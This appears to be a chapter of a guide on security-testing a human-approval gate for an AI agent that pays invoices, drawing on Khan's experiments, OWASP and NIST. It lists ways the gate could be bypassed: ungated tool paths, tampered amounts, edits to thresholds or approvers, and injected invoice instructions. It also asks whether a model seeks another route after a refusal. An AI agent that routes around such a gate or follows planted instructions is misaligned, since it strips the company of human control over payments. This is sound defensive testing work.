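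A static check, which reads a program's code without running it, can find some of the paths that people forget. Khan wrote one that flags direct calls to consequential functions made outside the wrapper that requests approval from the gate. It can't follow calls whose targets the program chooses only while running, or inspect components from other suppliers. A flagged call is probably a gap, but a check that flags nothing shows little more than that the developers avoided the most obvious mistake. Checking a workflow's plan has a similar limit because, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, a plan can appear fully covered while the running software takes a route missing from the plan.

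Operating system restrictions catch forgotten paths more reliably, but they also need testing. To test them, Khan wrote a stand-in for a forgotten tool and had it try to write a file, connect to another program on the same machine and share memory with that program. All three attempts succeeded without the restrictions and failed with them, while requests to the gate still went through. Before testing a feature that limits writing to particular folders, Khan confirmed that the computer blocked a write when nothing was permitted, because a machine that did not enforce the feature might have produced a false pass.

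### Measuring at the bank

The tester should judge every test by the dummy bank's record, because a harness can report a run as cancelled just before one of its tools makes a payment, as several frameworks did in Khan's experiments. Khan counts an action as executed once the tool can no longer undo it by itself. For a payment, that is roughly when the bank accepts the instruction. The record must include the amount, currency, account, credential and time of each payment, so that the tester can check whether the payment came before or after the manager's decision.

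The tester should write down the pass condition before running the test, as Khan did, because it is easy to explain away an odd result afterwards. Each test also has to run longer than the longest retry period or time limit in the system, because a payment that arrives ten minutes after a rejection is still a failure.

Each batch of tests also needs a control: an ordinary payment with a valid approval, which must go through exactly once. If the connection to the dummy bank is broken, no payment can go through, so every refusal test will pass and only the control will fail.

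### The test plan for the invoice gate

| Property or event | Condition to create | Required result at the dummy bank |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | The manager approves 48,000 euros for the supplier. | One payment of that amount to that account. |
| **Coverage** | A script requests the payment without any approval, once for each path on the list and once under an unknown tool name. | No payment. |
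| **Binding** | The manager approves 48,000 euros, and the script then submits 84,000. Further runs change only the account, the currency or the invoice number. | No payment until the manager approves the new instruction. |
| **Authenticity** | The approval comes from an employee without authority, from the person who requested the payment, or from the agent's own account. | No payment. |
| **Single use** | The script delivers one approval twice, first in sequence and then at the same instant. | One payment. |
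| **Expiry** | The script delivers an approval just after its time limit. | No payment. |
| **Fail closed** | The authenticator is unreachable, answers after the deadline, or returns an error, an empty reply or an unknown word. | No payment, then or later. |
| **Faithful display** | The tester records what the phone shows and then approves the payment. | The amount, currency, payee and account match those on the screen. |
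| **Parallel work** | While one approval is pending, the same step requests a second payment that also needs approval. The manager rejects both. | No payment before or after the decision. |
| **Restart** | The tester stops the harness, the gate or the executor at different moments before and after approval. | One payment at most, and none without approval. |
| **Cancellation** | The tester cancels the run and then taps "approve" on the old notice. | No payment. |
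| **Changed configuration** | With the agent's permissions, a script tries to raise the 10,000-euro threshold, edit the list of approvers, relabel the payment tool and register a new phone. Another run removes the policy file. | Every change fails, and the 48,000-euro payment still waits for approval. Without a policy file, no payment. |

Much of this section follows the *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for banks, developers and security testers from OWASP, a large community of software security specialists. It was written with online banking in mind, where the danger is malware on the customer's computer. An agent's harness is in a similar position to that computer because it prepares the request and an attacker may influence it.

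According to OWASP, nobody should be able to change the outcome by altering, adding or removing data on the customer's side, or by causing an error there. The binding test covers altered data, but a tester should also add and remove fields, particularly any that control the check itself, such as the input that let a model turn off approval in Amazon's Strands Agents.

OWASP also requires the software to enforce the order of the steps. Usually, someone enters the payment details and requests authorisation, the system contacts the approver, the approver checks the details and answers, and the system validates the answer and pays. The tester should try to start each step early and to skip each one. Because approval happens in steps, the binding test needs two versions, one that changes the amount while the manager is still reviewing it and one that changes it after the manager has answered.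 OWASP recommends a final check tied to the payment, which should stop both changes. It also advises investigating any attempt to change the details, so a good gate would raise an alert as well as refuse the payment.

*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft on signed approvals, requires that whoever starts an action not approve it, and that the company running the approval service not hold the approver's signing key. Even a tester with full access to the service should therefore be unable to forge an approval that the executor accepts. If approvals arrive as signed tokens, the tester can also change one field at a time, and the executor should refuse each altered token. The required fields in *OASNT*, for example, include fingerprints of the action and of the displayed text, a single-use number and an expiry time.

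Phone registration needs to be tested with the manager's password alone, as well as with the agent's permissions. OWASP wants users to approve a replacement authenticator with their current one, so a tester who knows only the password should not be able to register a new phone.

The display test depends on where the text comes from. *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, describes an approach in which the service that will act on the payment sends its own version of the details to the user. A program can compare the two versions as data, but somebody also has to look at a real phone, because a long supplier name may push the account number off the screen. OWASP accepts a partial account number when a device can't conveniently handle the whole one. That weakens the test, since two accounts can share the visible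 digits. A company that approves 48,000-euro payments would do better to choose a device that shows the whole number.

### Creating faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see what happens. The attack on a Duo customer that CISA described in 2022 succeeded because nobody had found out what the login software did when it could not reach its server. A tester can find this out in a few minutes by disconnecting the authenticator in the isolated copy.

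Khan's tests of SoundGate, the gate that runs outside the agent framework, show how to test a gate fully against an outage. When SoundGate had never been started, the wrapped tool did nothing. When Khan killed SoundGate in the middle of a session, the next action was refused. After a restart, a new action went through, but an action that SoundGate had already released before the crash did not go through again. A gate that lost its record of used approvals during a restart would pass the first two checks and fail the last.

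Testing how a gate handles a slow authenticator takes at least two runs. Khan set a half-second time limit and let one request exceed it. A timer rejected that request, and SoundGate then refused a valid approval that arrived late. A second request, approved in time, went through normally.

To test the worst kind of ambiguity, the tester can have the dummy bank accept a payment and then drop its confirmation, so that the executor doesn't know whether the money has left. The test fails if the executor pays again. Bindschaedler and colleagues' workflow blocks further actions on the same target or requests a fresh review when an external system has acted but the approval ledger has no record of it. For the invoice, the executor should check with the bank whether the payment went through before it does anything else.

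Restart tests should run on the same kind of machine as the real gate. Khan crashed LangGraph at the same point on two computers while it was saving its progress. Only one computer repeated an action it had already carried out. This happened because LangGraph wrote two records without ensuring which reached the disk first. Several other developers reproduced the repeated action on other operating systems.

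Khan tried five pause lengths between zero and two seconds, 20 times each, and the length made no difference, so the test for parallel work can be quick.

### When to leave the model out

Most of these tests should use a script instead of a language model, as Khan's did, because a well-behaved model might never make the request the gate has to refuse. Scripted tests also need few resources, and their failures are easier to reproduce.

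Some questions are about the model and can't be answered without it:

- How often does it request approval on a path that has no gate?
- What does it do after a refusal, and does it look for another route?
- How often does it combine a payment with other actions in one step?
- Does an invoice with hidden instructions change any of this?

A few ordinary runs with the real model are also worthwhile, because they show whether its requests have the same form as the script's.

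A test with a real model can show zero failures because of the service used to reach the model. When Khan reached Llama 3.3, Gemini and DeepSeek through one shared service, the models combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup in at most 0.3% of the relevant runs. Khan then tested tasks with only harmless lookups, which were safe to combine. GPT-4o combined them in 12 of 15 trials, but the other three models never did in 90. Something about the service or how it was used had apparently suppressed combinations of any kind. Through a different provider, Llama produced the risky combination in 64 of 769 usable runs, or about 8%. A company that tests a model through one service and then deploys it through another could likewise mistake this suppression for caution.

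### Random tests, model checking and planted faults

A table of tests covers only the situations its writer thought of. Random tests can add others by varying the amounts, the timing, the order of events and the moment of a crash. Khan sent SoundGate 180,000 malformed messages, including random bytes, forged approvals and requests in the wrong order. None made it release an action. After each kind of message, Khan confirmed that SoundGate still remembered earlier decisions and that a valid request still worked. Without the valid request, a program that had crashed on the first message would have passed.

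Model checking examines every possible order of events in a simplified description of the gate, so it is good at finding rare combinations, such as a rejection that arrives just after the payment. The size and accuracy of the description limit what it can find. For example, it can't discover a payment path that the description leaves out. Khan also tried to check the SoundGate program itself in this way, but the search never got past Rust's standard library to the gate's own logic. For most companies, model checking is probably worth the effort only for a small core that decides whether to release an action.

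Neither method shows whether the tests themselves can catch faults. Khan therefore deliberately put five faults into SoundGate, one at a time. Tests that sent requests one after another caught four of them. The fifth had an effect only when a decision and a cancellation arrived together, and a tool that tries every order in which two competing threads can run caught it. A company can do something similar in an afternoon by switching off the comparison of amounts in its isolated copy and running the binding test. If the test still passes, it does not check that comparison.

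### How many clean trials are enough

Call the chance that the gate fails in a single trial *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean trials, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With 1,000 payments a year, that would still allow one unapproved payment annually. After 100 clean trials, the company can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 3%. Equivalently, Khan calculates that a fault that occurs 3% of the time has a 4.8% chance of never appearing in 100 runs. At one trial a second, 3,000 trials take 50 minutes, and the 30,000 needed for a bound of 0.01% take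 a little over eight hours.

The formula works only if the trials vary at random in whatever might cause a failure. Sending the same request 3,000 times to a program that always gives the same answer amounts to one trial. Even with random variation, the bound applies only to the mix of situations that the tests drew from. For example, SoundGate matched its mathematical model on 12 million random operations, which bounds the rate of disagreement between the two at about one in four million, but only for operations generated in the same way. An attacker will deliberately choose an unusual situation, which the bound may not cover.

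The bound also has no bearing on a path that nobody tried. Let *c* be the share of payments that use tested paths, and let *q* be the failure rate on the rest. The overall rate could then be as high as

*c* × 3/*n* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 payments went through a forgotten tool with no gate, so *c* is 0.95 and *q* is 1. With 3,000 clean trials on the gated tool, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. Three million clean trials would reduce this only to 5.0%, so an afternoon spent looking for forgotten credentials would help far more than running more trials.

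Trials on one path also don't count toward the bound for another. If 3,000 trials are split evenly over six paths, each path gets 500, and the bound for each is 0.6%.

When a trial fails, the company shouldn't accept some rate of failure, because a failure in unchanging code has a cause that somebody can find and repair. After the repair, the count of trials starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested different software.

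### Official checklists and retesting

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a broader list of 191 requirements for AI systems, each meant to be testable. Its chapters on agents and on the Model Context Protocol are the most relevant to approval gates. Of the three requirement levels, OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems and describes level 3 as suitable for high-value targets and regulated industries. Level 3 seems right for an agent that can pay suppliers. An accompanying wiki suggests how to verify each requirement and what evidence to collect. Requirement numbers can change between editions, so a test report should include the version. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard in September.

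SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing the controls in its security catalogue, has assessors examine documents and settings, interview staff and test the mechanism. To assess dual authorisation, for instance, an assessor might read the rule, ask the two approvers how they apply it, and try to release a payment with only one approval. The interviews are easy to neglect, but somebody in the finance department may know that the bank also accepts payments by telephone, which no scan of the company's computers would reveal.

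On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on adopting agents. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the guidance recommends comprehensive testing, progressive deployment and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. Progressive deployment suits a payment gate well because the agent could start with a low daily limit, enforced by the bank, which the company could raise as the gate continues to pass its tests.

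A result is valid only for the system as it was on the day of the test. The company should repeat the tests after any change to the agent framework, the authenticator, the tools or the policy. Because most of them are scripts, it is simpler to run the whole set each time than to work out which ones a change might affect. Some changes still need special attention:

- **Framework:** Updates can change what happens during a pause or a restart, even when the company's own code stays the same.
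- **Authenticator:** OWASP warns that developers often build a new approval method on top of old code, which may still accept the old method. The test should include an approval in the old form, and the executor should refuse it.
- **Tools:** Each new tool may bring a new path and a new credential, so the company has to update the list before it runs the tests.
- **Policy:** If the threshold rises from 10,000 to 20,000 euros, the tests need payments just above and just below the new figure.

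A new model doesn't affect the scripted tests, but the tests that involve a model have to start again.

Some changes happen without the company deciding on them. The bank may add a new way to pay, or an attacker may create an account. After the Duo attack, CISA advised checking routinely for unauthorised changes, such as additional accounts, and auditing administrators' accounts regularly. The list of paths and credentials needs a similar review on fixed dates.

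The isolated copy can also stop matching the real gate over time. To test the real gate safely, the company could require approval for payments of any amount to a second account that it owns. Each week, a script can then try to send one cent to that account without approval, and somebody should get an alert if the cent arrives.
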